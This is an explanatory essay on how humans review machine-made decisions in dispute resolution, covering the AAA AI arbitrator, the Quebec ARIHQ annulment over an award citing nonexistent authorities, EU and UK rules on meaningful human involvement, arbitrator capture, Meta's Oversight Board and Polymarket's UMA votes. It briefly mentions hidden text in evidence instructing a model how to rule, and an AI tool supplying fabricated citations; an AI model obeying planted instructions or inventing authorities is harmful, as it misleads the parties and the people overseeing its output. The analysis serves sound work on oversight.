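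The department has since reduced the Board's capacity and tried to reduce its duties. In April 2025 it cut the number of members from 28 to 15. In February 2026 it issued a rule under which the Board would dismiss appeals by default unless a majority of the permanent members voted to hear the case (PolicyRisk, *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals*, 2026). The rule also cut the time for filing an appeal to 10 days. The American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA, 2026) objected that the rule would shift errors and caseloads to the federal courts.

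Judge Randolph Moss set aside the 2026 rule's mandatory dismissals on March 8, the day before the rule was to take effect, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EOIR and DOJ issue final rule changing BIA administrative appellate review regulations* (2026). *New BIA Procedural Rules* (Sury, 2026) explains that several of the rule's other provisions were still not in effect in June. The rule would have given most people who appealed no review at all, which is worse for them than a quick look. But the lack of review would have been obvious, whereas an affirmance without opinion lets the Justice Department say that someone reviewed the case.

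### Deciding first, and giving reasons

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the machine's. Green cites experiments in which this improved joint decisions, and Barot suggests why it might. In one study, doctors' diagnoses got better or worse with the quality of the advice they received, whether they believed the advice came from an AI system or a person, possibly because they had not yet formed a view of their own.

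*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that people already inclined to think hard benefit most, and that users tend to abandon products that demand the effort. Paid reviewers can't quit as easily, but they can enter a careless first answer.

For escalated cases, the marketplace could go further and never show reviewers the panel's answer, so that they can't copy it. If a reviewer working this way were right 90% of the time, they would leave 100 errors in the 1,000 cases above, compared with 210 for reviewer A. Hiding the answer makes less sense for cases the marketplace closes automatically, because the panel is right about 98% of the time on those and a reviewer working without its answer would usually do worse.

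These experiments offer little support for asking the machine for reasons, but reviewers could benefit from something quicker to verify. People are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*. A reviewer can check a list of matching reviews, with their line numbers, in a minute or two, while a fluent paragraph on why the dataset meets the listing takes as long to check as the dataset.

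Operators can also ask reviewers for reasons. Allegheny County requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for an override, a practice that Green says researchers should evaluate. If approvals require neither, agreeing with the machine is easier than overriding it, and the rule may produce the rubber-stamping it was meant to prevent. The marketplace could ask for the same short entry whether the reviewer approves or overrides, such as the reviewer's own count of duplicates.

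### Planted errors and second reviewers

Threat Image Projection, a system used in airport security, unpredictably inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray scans and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. EDPS recommends it as a model for keeping reviewers alert. The marketplace could add 20 invented cases to each reviewer's month, ten with a wrong panel answer and ten with a right one. After six months, a reviewer who had caught 36 of the 60 wrong answers would have a catch rate of 60%, plus or minus about 12 percentage points. The cases with right answers are necessary because without them a reviewer who overrode everything would get a perfect score.

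The invented cases must resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot the fakes. Invented cases also measure attention better than skill, because their writers have to be sure of the answers and so tend to avoid hard questions. Anthropic's study is good evidence that planted errors can expose inattention, but it used only one per session and does not show that planting errors makes people more attentive.

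A second reviewer can help if they don't see the first one's answer, which they may otherwise simply approve. If two reviewers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree in 82% of cases and are both wrong in only 1%. A third person can settle the other 18%. This more than doubles the cost, and, as with Kota's models, the benefit shrinks if both reviewers start from the same misleading material.

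### The time budget

All these remedies take time. Suppose the marketplace has ten reviewers, each with 120 hours a month for cases after meetings, training and leave. Together they have 72,000 minutes for 5,300 cases, or 13.6 minutes per case. If the marketplace also sends a tenth of the cases to a blind second reviewer and adds 20 planted cases to each reviewer's monthly load, the number of reviews rises to 6,030 and the time for each falls to 11.9 minutes. Allowing 20 minutes per review would take 17 reviewers.

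Barot reports that very short deliberation leads people to follow the algorithm closely. A cap on caseload would guard against that. At 20 minutes per case, ten reviewers can decide 3,600 cases a month, leaving 1,700 of the 5,300 without human review. For those 1,700, the marketplace could choose cases where all three models agreed but with low confidence, and let the panel's answer stand. In Kota's test, about 25% of such answers were wrong, so about 420 errors would remain. If the reviewers are right 90% of the time, they would add 360 errors, for a total of about 780.

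Reviewers who rushed through all 5,300 cases would leave fewer errors than that only if they were still right more than 85% of the time. The faster pace is therefore justified if it lowers accuracy by less than five points. The marketplace can measure the loss by giving reviewers 20 minutes for some randomly chosen cases and 13 for others, then auditing both groups. If it caps the caseload, it should tell the parties in the other 1,700 cases that no human reviewed their case, so that they know to appeal.

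## When a human signature counts as a human decision

The marketplace's ten reviewers can handle 3,600 cases a month, and every ruling in those cases has a reviewer's name on it. The parties therefore know whom to blame for a mistake, but a reviewer can sign a ruling without having decided anything. Courts and regulators have begun to work out what a person must do before a machine's draft counts as that person's decision.

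### Drafting, recommending, ratifying and deciding

Suppose an AI model writes a two-page ruling that awards the buyer $400 for the duplicate reviews, and a human reviewer signs it. If the reviewer counted the duplicates and settled on $400 before asking the model to write up the reasons, the reviewer decided the case and the model only drafted the ruling. The reviewer also decided the case if the model recommended $400 and the reviewer then opened the file, checked the count and found nothing to change. But if the reviewer read only the model's two pages, found them sensible and signed, the reviewer ratified a decision that the model had made.

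The ruling's wording is the same in each case. A reviewer decides a case only if they use the evidence to form their own answers to the questions that determine the result, and have the power to act on those answers. Here the questions are how many reviews are duplicates and what refund would be fair. A reviewer who has answered both can let software word the ruling, but polishing every sentence without answering either is only editing.

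### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

On November 3, 2025, the American Arbitration Association opened an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that involve two parties and need no live witnesses, according to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Faegre Drinker reports that the arbitrator's developers trained it on arbitrators' reasoning from more than 1,500 of the association's construction cases. The association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) set out the procedure.

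Both sides must first agree to AI-led arbitration. The claimant pays $2,500 to file and gets the money back if the other side refuses. If both agree, they consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, which a human arbitrator then reviews, validates and finalizes. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Rules, Forms, and Fees* describes a larger role for the human, stating that a human arbitrator "always decides the outcome". Both descriptions can be accurate only if the arbitrator treats the preliminary decision as a recommendation.

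Each side then has ten business days to submit its arguments and evidence, and the claimant has another ten to reply. The AI summarizes the submissions, and the parties check and comment on the summaries, which is useful because they know best what they argued. But they do not see the draft award, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. A builder can therefore correct a misread invoice in the summary but not a bad inference the AI later draws from that invoice.

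The software also picks the human arbitrator from the association's list, and a party can object to the choice. The arbitrator reviews the summaries and the parties' comments, gives feedback on the AI's analysis of the key issues, and then considers the amounts. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of it and must normally sign within five business days after the parties' comment stage ends. After signing, the arbitrator can correct only clerical and calculation errors.

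The feedback on key issues is probably the step that does most to make the decision the arbitrator's own, because arbitrators give their view on the disputed points before they see any amounts. For a time, though, a software fault let them go on to the amounts without completing this step. The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* for July 2026 list the fault as fixed, but they also list a remaining problem, in which one page may wrongly indicate that the claimant submitted no position statement. An arbitrator who relied on the screen might miss this error, which opening the file would reveal at once. The rules require arbitrators to work diligently but do not expressly require them to read the exhibits.

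Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the AI arbitrator had produced no awards as of March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. In July it still handled only claims for money and did not offer binding arbitration in California. Mondaq reported in mid-2026 that the association planned to add other kinds of dispute later in the year but had not yet named them. Its claims of 20–25% faster decisions and savings of at least 35% come from early testing.

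The association has not published how often its arbitrators change the AI's draft. That rate would give a first indication of whether arbitrators decide cases themselves or just approve the AI's decisions, provided it counted changes to the result separately from changes to the wording. It would still have the limits of any override rate.

Comparing arbitrators' decisions on old case files would reveal more. Suppose two arbitrators working alone pick different winners in 12 of 100 files. If the AI is about as good as a colleague, an arbitrator who sees its draft should also disagree with it about 12 times. If the arbitrator disagrees only twice, the draft has removed ten disagreements, either by persuading the arbitrator or by making it easy not to think. Asking the arbitrators to explain those ten cases without the draft would help show which.

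### ARIHQ v. Santé Québec

The parties had not agreed to any use of AI in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*, which Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court decided on April 22, 2026. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* calls it the first publicly reported case in which a court annulled an award over AI-generated reasoning.

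Osman, a company that houses adults in need of care, claimed about C$1,225,000 from a public health authority for places it said it had kept available between 2019 and 2022. The contract gave it 90 days to put a dispute in writing. The authority refused to pay in November 2021, and Osman's trade association, ARIHQ, sent the written notice in August 2024. The parties chose Michel Jeanniot as arbitrator from a list of ten in the contract. He held a half-day hearing and dismissed the claim as too late.

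Jeanniot's award cited a scholarly article that nobody could find, as well as three court decisions and an arbitration award that did not exist. The court decisions' reference numbers led to unrelated cases. A real ruling had a number similar to the missing award's, but it concerned a deadline set by statute, so it did not support his point about deadlines in contracts. He cited no other authorities for his own reasoning, and the remaining citations were in his summaries of the parties' arguments.

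Osman and ARIHQ gave the court two reasons to annul the award. The first was public policy. They argued that the 90-day limit was unlawful because Quebec law gives people three years to sue over a broken contract and forbids them to agree on a different period. Sheehan rejected this. A Quebec court may not re-examine the merits of an award, and even a mistake about a public-policy rule does not justify annulment unless the result itself conflicts with fundamental principles. This result did not, because Quebec's Court of Appeal had already enforced a 120-day notice requirement in a construction contract.

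The second reason succeeded. Quebec law allows annulment when an arbitration does not follow the agreed procedure, and Sheehan held that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's decision. He drew support from the arbitrator's duty to keep deliberations secret, which is meant to ensure that the award reflects only the arbitrator's opinion. He also relied on the value of writing reasons. The Court of Appeal had observed that judges often discover a first impression is wrong only when they try to justify it. A reviewer who settles on $400 and has a model write the reasons loses that opportunity to find a mistake.

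Arbitrators may still use clerks, research assistants and translators, as long as they remain responsible for the reasoning. But the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' guideline, quoted in Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment*, advises against using AI tools for legal research or analysis that could influence the decision.

Sheehan asked how serious the breach was, whether it undermined the integrity of the process, and how far it affected the award. The health authority argued that he needed expert evidence to find that Jeanniot had used AI. Sheehan replied that the ordinary civil standard applied, so the fact need only be more likely than not. Because every authority behind the reasoning was fictitious, he concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and "abdicated his role of reviewing the outcome". He annulled the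 award, ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days, and awarded costs. He added that an award might survive if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a less important issue.

The evidence proves that nobody checked the citations, but it is weaker proof that software made the decision. Jeanniot told *Global Arbitration Review*, as quoted by Mayer Brown, that he wrote the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to supply more authorities, which he did not verify. If so, he decided the case himself and delegated only the search for further authorities to support it. That is still a serious failing, and a California law, SB 574, would cover it. According to CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), an arbitrator may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties and, where practical, letting them comment.

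It is also uncertain how much the false citations affected the result. Sheehan thought that checking them might have led Jeanniot to reconsider. But a careful search could have turned up the Court of Appeal's ruling on the 120-day requirement, which supports the deadline, although the judgment also mentions an arbitrator who had reached a different conclusion on the same issue. The new arbitrator could reasonably decide either way, which is a good reason to hold a new arbitration.

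### When the citations are real

Suppose an arbitrator in a C$1 million building dispute signs an AI-drafted decision after four minutes, without ever having opened the case file. Every citation in the draft is real and supports the point it is cited for.

By Sheehan's reasoning, this is a worse breach than the one Jeanniot described because the arbitrator formed no view at all. The judgment quotes a maxim that whoever decides must hear. It is harder to show that the breach affected the award. If the draft is sound, reading the file might have changed nothing, and a new arbitration would cost both sides money to reach the same result. A court that put most weight on the outcome could let the award stand. Annulling it, which gives most weight to the parties' choice of arbitrator, seems the better reading of *ARIHQ*, since they paid for a judgment that the arbitrator never made.

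Courts in other countries would probably disagree about the case. In England, according to Mayer Brown, a challenger must show that the arbitrator might well have reached a different conclusion without the irregularity. French law requires an arbitrator to be a natural person, so a court there could annul an award that software had in effect decided. Most courts that apply the New York Convention look for a substantial defect or a link between the defect and the result, according to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*. In the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act allows challenges only on narrow grounds. The law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government that he doubted an invented citation alone would be enough, and this case does not involve one.

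Proof is the bigger obstacle. Osman's lawyers could look up the citations, whereas LaPaglia, in his case against Valve, had little evidence beyond timing and style. A well-made draft contains no false citations for the losing party to find. Deliberations are secret, and parties who use the American Arbitration Association's AI rules agree not to call the arbitrator as a witness. They can request case documents, but the association decides which are privileged or confidential. As AI tools get better at citing real cases, false citations like those that exposed Jeanniot's award will become rarer, even if arbitrators read no more than before.

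A log of which documents the arbitrator opened, and when, would settle the four-minute case, because it can show that an arbitrator did not read the file. It cannot prove that an arbitrator thought about the file, since anyone can leave a document open on a screen. Better evidence of a decision would be something the arbitrator produced independently, such as a note made before the draft arrived or a calculation that the draft does not contain.

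### What European and British law asks for

The same question arises in data protection law because some safeguards apply only to "solely" automated decisions, so an organisation can avoid them by showing real human involvement. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people generally have a right not to face a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. According to DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), European regulators count human involvement only if it is meaningful and the person has the authority and competence to change the result.

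In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, if the marketplace's reviewers nearly always follow the panel, the panel's vote could legally be the decision, even if a reviewer signs it afterwards.

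The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, notice faults, override their results and stop them. The Act's high-risk list includes AI that helps judges research and apply the law, and AI used similarly in out-of-court dispute resolution. If such a system's output significantly affects someone, Article 86 gives that person a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

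Articles 14 and 86 of the EU AI Act were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone Article 14 and the other requirements for listed high-risk systems until December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the high-risk classification, which was also postponed, so people may not be able to make much use of it before then.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's 2026 checklist, written for EU institutions, comes closest to listing evidence that a human made the decision. According to DLA Piper's summary, it covers whether an organisation has trained its reviewers, keeps logs, measures how many errors the reviewers detect, investigates failures and lets reviewers suspend the system. The statutes are less specific, so the table below is partly inferred from their wording.

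| Test | Evidence that should help | Evidence that should not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | Cases in which reviewers departed from the machine's result, with what else they considered | A signature on a refusal that followed from the score |
| UK 2025 Act | A record of what the reviewer examined in the case at issue | A policy stating that humans review every decision |
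| AI Act, Article 14 | Trials in which trained users spotted faults and overrode the system | An override button that users do not know when to press |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An account of what the AI did in this case and why the result followed | A general description of the software |
| Supervisor's checklist | Logs, training records, error-detection rates and changes made after failures | An organisation chart with a human at the end |

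The arbitrator who signed after four minutes would fail the British test, and probably the GDPR one too if the dispute involved an individual. The software could still pass Article 14, which covers what a system lets people do. A separate provision, Article 26, also postponed, requires the organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not guarantee that a competent person with enough time will read a particular file.

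### Agreeing to no human at all

If a human signature can mean so little, the parties might prefer to do without one. An arbitrator's power comes from the parties' agreement. They can choose an engineer over a lawyer, or waive a hearing to save money, and it is not obvious why they should not be able to choose software too. Arbitration Matters argues that an arbitrator may not hand the decision to an AI system but the parties may. An openly automated decision is also more honest than one that a human signs without reading, and the parties do not pay for a review they never receive.

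The argument is strongest for small sums. The association's $2,500 filing fee is more than the $2,000 at stake in the dataset dispute. Even the marketplace's reviewer costs about $20 per case, for 20 minutes at $60 an hour. If the panel is right 89.6% of the time and a human deciding afresh is right 90% of the time, the human's extra accuracy is worth only $8 in a $2,000 dispute and 16 cents in a $40 one. If the human is right 95% of the time, it is worth $108 and $2.16. Two firms could sensibly pay for that more accurate reviewer in the $2,000 dispute but not in the $40 one.

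Besides adding accuracy, a human may notice hidden instructions in the evidence or a claim that nobody agreed to submit. Consent means less when users only click through standard terms. The American Arbitration Association's rules handle this well, because a respondent who refuses the AI process can still have an ordinary arbitration if the contract provides for one. Users of a marketplace that offers only AI adjudication have no comparable choice.

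Courts might not enforce such an agreement anyway. France requires arbitrators to be natural persons, which is a clear obstacle. Under the EU's GDPR, a person can explicitly consent to a solely automated decision but keeps the right to ask for human intervention afterwards. That rule would not apply if two companies had a dispute that involved no personal data.

American law is unsettled. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that the Federal Arbitration Act requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, which favours letting the parties choose. But she doubted that an award would stand if no human had signed off on it. California's SB 574, which became law on September 30, 2026, forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. It makes no exception for parties who consent,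 though it does not expressly address a process with no arbitrator. Reed Smith (2026) concluded from an earlier draft that arbitrations based in California could not use the association's AI arbitrator. Horton thinks a complete state ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with the federal Act.

Companies could avoid some of this uncertainty by not calling the result an award. Their contract could instead make a payment depend on the software's answer, as leases can tie rent to a price index. The winner would lose the fast-track court enforcement available for awards, but would rarely need it if the money were already in escrow.

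Consent also removes most of the grounds for a later challenge. Osman won because Jeanniot had not followed the procedure the parties chose, but a party who agreed to let a machine decide cannot object that it did. The contract should therefore state which failures undo the result, such as hidden text instructing the model how to rule. Without such a term, a buyer might turn to the fraud ground in section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act, but that would help only if a court first accepted that a decision made without a human was an award.

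## Capture through appointment and payment

In the Quebec case, the parties chose their arbitrator from a list of ten names in the contract. A party that knows how each of the ten has ruled before can gain an advantage in that choice without doing anything improper. The advantage grows if the same party also pays the arbitrator, brings further cases or can end the appointment.

Capture is an interested party's control or steady influence over a decider, whereas bribery buys a particular ruling. For example, a marketplace reviewer may notice that colleagues who order many refunds do not get their contracts renewed, and start to favour sellers without being asked.

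Honest bias is a leaning that no interested party produced. For example, a reviewer who used to sell data may sincerely think that buyers complain too much. This bias becomes a means of capture if the marketplace hires reviewers because they hold it. A reviewer who sees only one side's information, such as the seller's delivery log, may also keep ruling wrongly for that side even though it has no power over them. That reviewer needs better evidence, and replacing them would not help.

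Capture works mainly through the power to appoint the decider, pay them, bring them repeat business, or dismiss them. The best measurements of it come from a setting where the parties choose the decider.

### Brokerage customers and their arbitrators

Almost every American brokerage contract requires customers to arbitrate disputes through FINRA, the industry's self-regulator. FINRA draws a list of arbitrators at random and sends it to both sides. Under the rules in force from 2007 to 2017, each list had ten names, and each side could strike four and rank the rest. Larger cases usually have three arbitrators, one from each of three lists. Arbitrators earn at least $75 an hour, but only for cases they hear.

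Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, examined 4,699 disputes between customers and financial advisers from 1998 to 2019. The median claim was $240,000, and the average award was 53% of the amount claimed. They measured each arbitrator's leaning by comparing that arbitrator's awards with others' awards in similar cases at the same place and time. They adjusted for the allegations, the financial product, the size of the claim and the adviser's record. They shrank the estimates towards the average because a few unusual cases can make a neutral arbitrator appear to lean one way.

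An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the claim, or $33,600 in the median case. Adding the arbitrators' identities to the analysis raised the share of variation in awards it explained from 19% to 55%. About half of that increase is noise, because the figure still reached 37% when the researchers shuffled arbitrators among cases at random. The remaining 18 points are a large effect, given that the arbitrator's identity should not affect the award.

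For 536 cases, the researchers also had the full random lists of candidate arbitrators. Arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50% more likely to get the case than those who gave above-average ones. If both sides had known the candidates equally well, each would have struck the other's favourites, and neither type would have had an advantage. Customers who hired a lawyer specialising in these cases got arbitrators whose awards were about eight points higher than those of the arbitrators assigned to customers who represented themselves.

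Egan and colleagues estimated the total cost to customers with a model in which firms know each arbitrator's leaning, customers do not, and arbitrators want to be selected. In the model, assigning arbitrators at random would raise the average award from 53% to 61% of the claim, or by about $60,000 on a claim of average size. Firms' skill at striking names accounts for about 60% of that difference. The rest arises because arbitrators lower their awards to avoid being struck, which affects even customers with expert lawyers. The $60,000 figure is less certain than the 50% selection gap because it depends on the model's estimate of what arbitrators would award if they were not trying to be selected.

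The same model suggests that some popular remedies would backfire. Doubling arbitrators' pay would lower the average award by six points, because arbitrators would have more reason to compete for each case. Giving each side six strikes instead of four would lower it by the same amount, since only the firms know how to use them.

### Whether settlements explain the pattern

Brokerage firms see many cases, so they may settle the claims they expect to lose and fight the weak ones. They would then win often even before neutral arbitrators, so a company's win rate is poor evidence of capture.

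The random lists avoid most of this problem. All the names on a list are candidates for the same case, so neither the strength of the claim nor a firm's earlier decision not to settle can explain why the industry-friendly names survive more often.

Settlements made after selection are harder to rule out, because the data cover only cases that ended in an award. If firms tended to settle after drawing a customer-friendly arbitrator, those cases would be missing from the data, and such arbitrators would seem to get fewer cases than they did. A rule change in 2007 is evidence that settlements don't fully explain the firms' advantage. Until then, each side could strike as many names as it liked. After FINRA imposed the limit of four, the advantage fell by more than half, as one would expect if it came mainly from striking.

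### Protecting the decider

Each of the following arrangements closes some channels and leaves others open.

| Decider | Who appoints | Who pays | Who brings repeat business | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. federal judge | The president, with the Senate's consent | The government, at a fixed salary | Frequent litigants, but the judge gains nothing from them | Congress, by impeachment |
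| FINRA arbitrator | Both parties, from a random list | FINRA, per case | Brokerage firms | FINRA, but firms can simply strike the name |
| Oversight Board member | A trust, with the Board leading the choice | The trust, with Meta's money | Users and Meta | The trust, but not over rulings on content |
| EU dispute body | A national regulator certifies it, and the user picks it | Mainly the platforms | Users and campaign groups | The regulator, by withdrawing certification |

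Federal judges have the strongest protection. They normally serve for life, Congress cannot cut their pay, and many courts assign cases at random. Their appointment is still political, and a judge drawn at random may know little about the subject. Tenure also protects bad judges. Members of the Board of Immigration Appeals lack these protections, so the Justice Department was able to shrink the Board in 2025.

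Arbitration relies more on disclosure. FINRA gives the parties a report on each listed arbitrator, covering employment history, conflicts of interest and past case numbers. A customer can use it to object to an arbitrator who has worked for the firm. But to detect a leaning that shows only across many past awards, the customer would have to repeat much of Egan and colleagues' analysis. Brokerage firms reportedly keep their own rankings of arbitrators. Arbitration providers also need repeat business, because companies choose which provider to name in their contracts. One provider, the National Arbitration Forum, stopped handling consumer cases in 2009.

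### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board is a group of outside experts who review Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) explains that the company would choose only a few initial members, who would help choose the others. The Board would then take the lead in choosing later members. Under the charter described in Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019), the trustees can remove members for misconduct but not for their rulings on content.

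Meta, then called Facebook, initially put $130 million into the trust and chose its individual trustees, according to Lawfare. It cannot take back money already committed, but it can decide whether to add more. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the Board's funding that year, planned further cuts and might stop paying after 2028. Meta then added $13 million, according to Social Media Today. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, the Board's co-chair, Carozza, said this would secure the Board's operations through 2028.

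The trust therefore prevents Meta from punishing the Board for a single ruling, but Meta could still let the Board run out of money after several years of rulings it dislikes. So far the Board has kept criticising Meta. Combs (2026), in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, reported in October on the Board's objections to the removal of posts connected with American protests and a Brazilian election. This is some evidence against full capture, though the need for money could still influence which cases the Board takes or how much it asks Meta to change.

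The Oversight Board can hear very few cases. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions, about one decision for every 8,600 appeals. In 2023 the Board overturned Meta's original decision in about 90% of its rulings, according to Social Media Today. Because the Board selects its cases, that rate cannot be applied to all of Meta's decisions. Nearly half of the 2024 decisions were summary decisions, which the Board issues when Meta reverses itself after the Board picks a case.

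The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, and the Board reports that the company has honoured them. Its policy recommendations require only a public reply. The Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* states that Meta has implemented 75% of its recommendations. The annual report's figure of 74% includes work in progress and things Meta says it already does. Published evidence showed that Meta had fully implemented only 60 of the 317 recommendations and partly implemented another 47.

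### Dispute bodies under EU law

Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets users take disputes with online platforms to private bodies that national regulators certify. A certified body must be independent and expert, and cannot tie its members' pay to the outcome. The platform pays most of the fees. It must engage in good faith, but the body's decisions do not bind it.

One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, started with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act*. RTÉ reported that it would then rely on fees charged to platforms for each case. Platforms do not choose the body, so the usual worry that it will favour whoever pays may be reversed. A body known for ruling in users' favour could attract more complaints and earn more fees. Egan and colleagues point to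 a similar theory about corporate bankruptcy, in which judges who want cases favour debtors because debtors can choose the court.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes and issued 10,285 decisions. It could review the disputed content in only 2,907 of those decisions, and it overturned the platform's decision in 59% of the cases it reviewed. In the other 7,378, the platform did not supply the content, and the centre ruled for the user by default. Counting these defaults would raise the reversal rate to 88%, but that figure would mostly measure how often platforms failed to send the content.

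The 59% figure does not show whether the centre favours users, because users and campaign groups choose what to challenge. The centre overturned only about 35% of the fewer than 150 account suspensions it could review, which is some evidence that it does not simply side with users.

Platforms have little reason to capture a body whose decisions they can ignore. Compliance with the centre's decisions appears poor, although no overall rate is available. The centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on complaints from three civil society groups and knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out.

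Most reversals happen inside the platforms. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports European Commission figures showing that platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested internally. An operator's own review process can correct many mistakes, at least when the operator has little at stake. A single post is worth almost nothing to a large platform, but the data marketplace loses a commission each time a reviewer orders a full refund.

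### Which channel the marketplace should close first

The marketplace picks the models, writes their instructions, and hires, pays and dismisses the reviewers. It should give up the power of appointment first. In Egan and colleagues' model, if arbitrators stopped caring about future work but firms could still strike names, the average award would rise by only about one point, compared with eight under random assignment. Giving reviewers secure jobs would likewise achieve little if the marketplace could still choose people who already favour sellers.

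The choice of models matters most, because the panel closes about 4,700 cases a month without a human. Suppose the marketplace tests two panels on old disputes and finds them equally accurate, but one orders refunds in 50% of cases and the other in 46%. If the marketplace picks the second, buyers will receive about 188 fewer refunds a month, even without any bribery or biased instructions.

An outside body, such as an arbitration association, could keep a set of test cases that the marketplace has not seen. It would use these cases to choose among the panels the marketplace proposes, checking errors that hurt buyers separately from errors that hurt sellers. It could also recruit the human reviewers and assign cases to them at random. The marketplace's owner could still write the published rules.

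The main drawback of excluding everyone with ties to data sellers is that the outside body will lose some of the people best able to tell a defective dataset from an ordinary one. People who understand the data trade have often worked in it, and some will share its outlook. About 40% of the arbitrators in the securities study had worked in that industry, and arbitrators who had faced customer complaints tended to give lower awards.

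Choosing an outsider over a specialist may be worth the loss of expertise. Suppose a specialist free of influence would be right 90% of the time, and half of all buyers deserve a refund. If the marketplace's influence makes the specialist refuse one in ten of the refunds they would have correctly ordered, their accuracy falls to 85.5%. An outsider who is right 86% of the time would do slightly better, and their mistakes would not necessarily fall mainly on buyers. An outsider who is right only 80% of the time would do worse. A specialist without a vote could help narrow the gap by explaining how the trade works in a written note that both parties can answer.

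The marketplace would still pay the outside body and could threaten to replace it, much as Meta can stop funding its Board. A multi-year contract paid in advance would weaken that threat until renewal approached.

Random assignment would also help expose a biased reviewer. If each of the ten reviewers decides 360 cases a month, and one orders refunds in 40% of them while the others average 50%, the difference is probably not due to chance. To find a bias that all ten share, the outside body would need a random audit by people with no connection to the marketplace.

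## Capture of token-holder votes at Polymarket

A data marketplace can ask an outside body to choose its reviewers. The prediction market Polymarket leaves most of its disputes to the token holders of the UMA oracle. Anyone can become a voter by buying UMA tokens and locking them up as a deposit (staking). Because voters aren't appointed, nobody can pack the panel through appointments, but anyone can buy influence over a result, even if they have bet on it.

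### From a proposal to a token vote

A Polymarket share pays $1 if its outcome wins and nothing if it loses. According to Polymarket's documentation, settlement starts when someone proposes an outcome and puts down a bond, typically $750. Anyone then has two hours to object. If nobody does, the market pays out on the proposed outcome, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.

A trader who objects must put down a bond of the same size. The first objection resets the question, and someone makes a new proposal with a new two-hour window. This corrects simple mistakes, such as a proposal made before the event is over, without a vote. If someone objects to the second proposal, UMA's token holders decide. They debate for 24 to 48 hours in UMA's channels on Discord, a chat service, and then vote for about 48 hours. A disputed market takes four to six days in all.

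Each vote counts in proportion to the voter's staked tokens, and an answer needs 65% to win. Voters submit their choices in secret and reveal them later. Voters in the minority lose part of their stake.

Only 253 of the 1,604 disputes that Nechepurenko counted up to November 2025 concerned a replacement proposal, the stage at which the token-holder vote can decide the market. Most votes are also about something simple. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) classified 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026 and found that 54% ended in "too early".

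The two-hour window is a separate weakness, because a false proposal succeeds if nobody notices it in time. A trader who stood to collect $200,000 from a false result would expect to profit from risking a $750 bond to propose it if the chance that nobody objected were above about 0.4%.

### After the November 2026 rewrite

Polymarket moved to new contracts in November 2026. Its documentation still describes the steps above, but the new contracts give named operators a large role in running them. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026), a security review of the program that connects the new contracts to UMA, describes their roles. Polymarket registers each question and forwards any later clarification of its rules. UMA's team opens the request for an answer and chooses the bond and the length of the challenge window. An approved account, called a resolver, must then settle the request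 before the result counts, and the code sets no time limit for this.

A first dispute still triggers a reset, in which the program automatically opens a replacement request and the market follows that instead. UMA's token holders still vote on the original request, but their answer doesn't affect the market. In early December, a market on bitcoin wallets attributed to the currency's anonymous inventor entered "final review" after traders had challenged two proposals, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026). That fits the old sequence, though the market may have opened before the switch.

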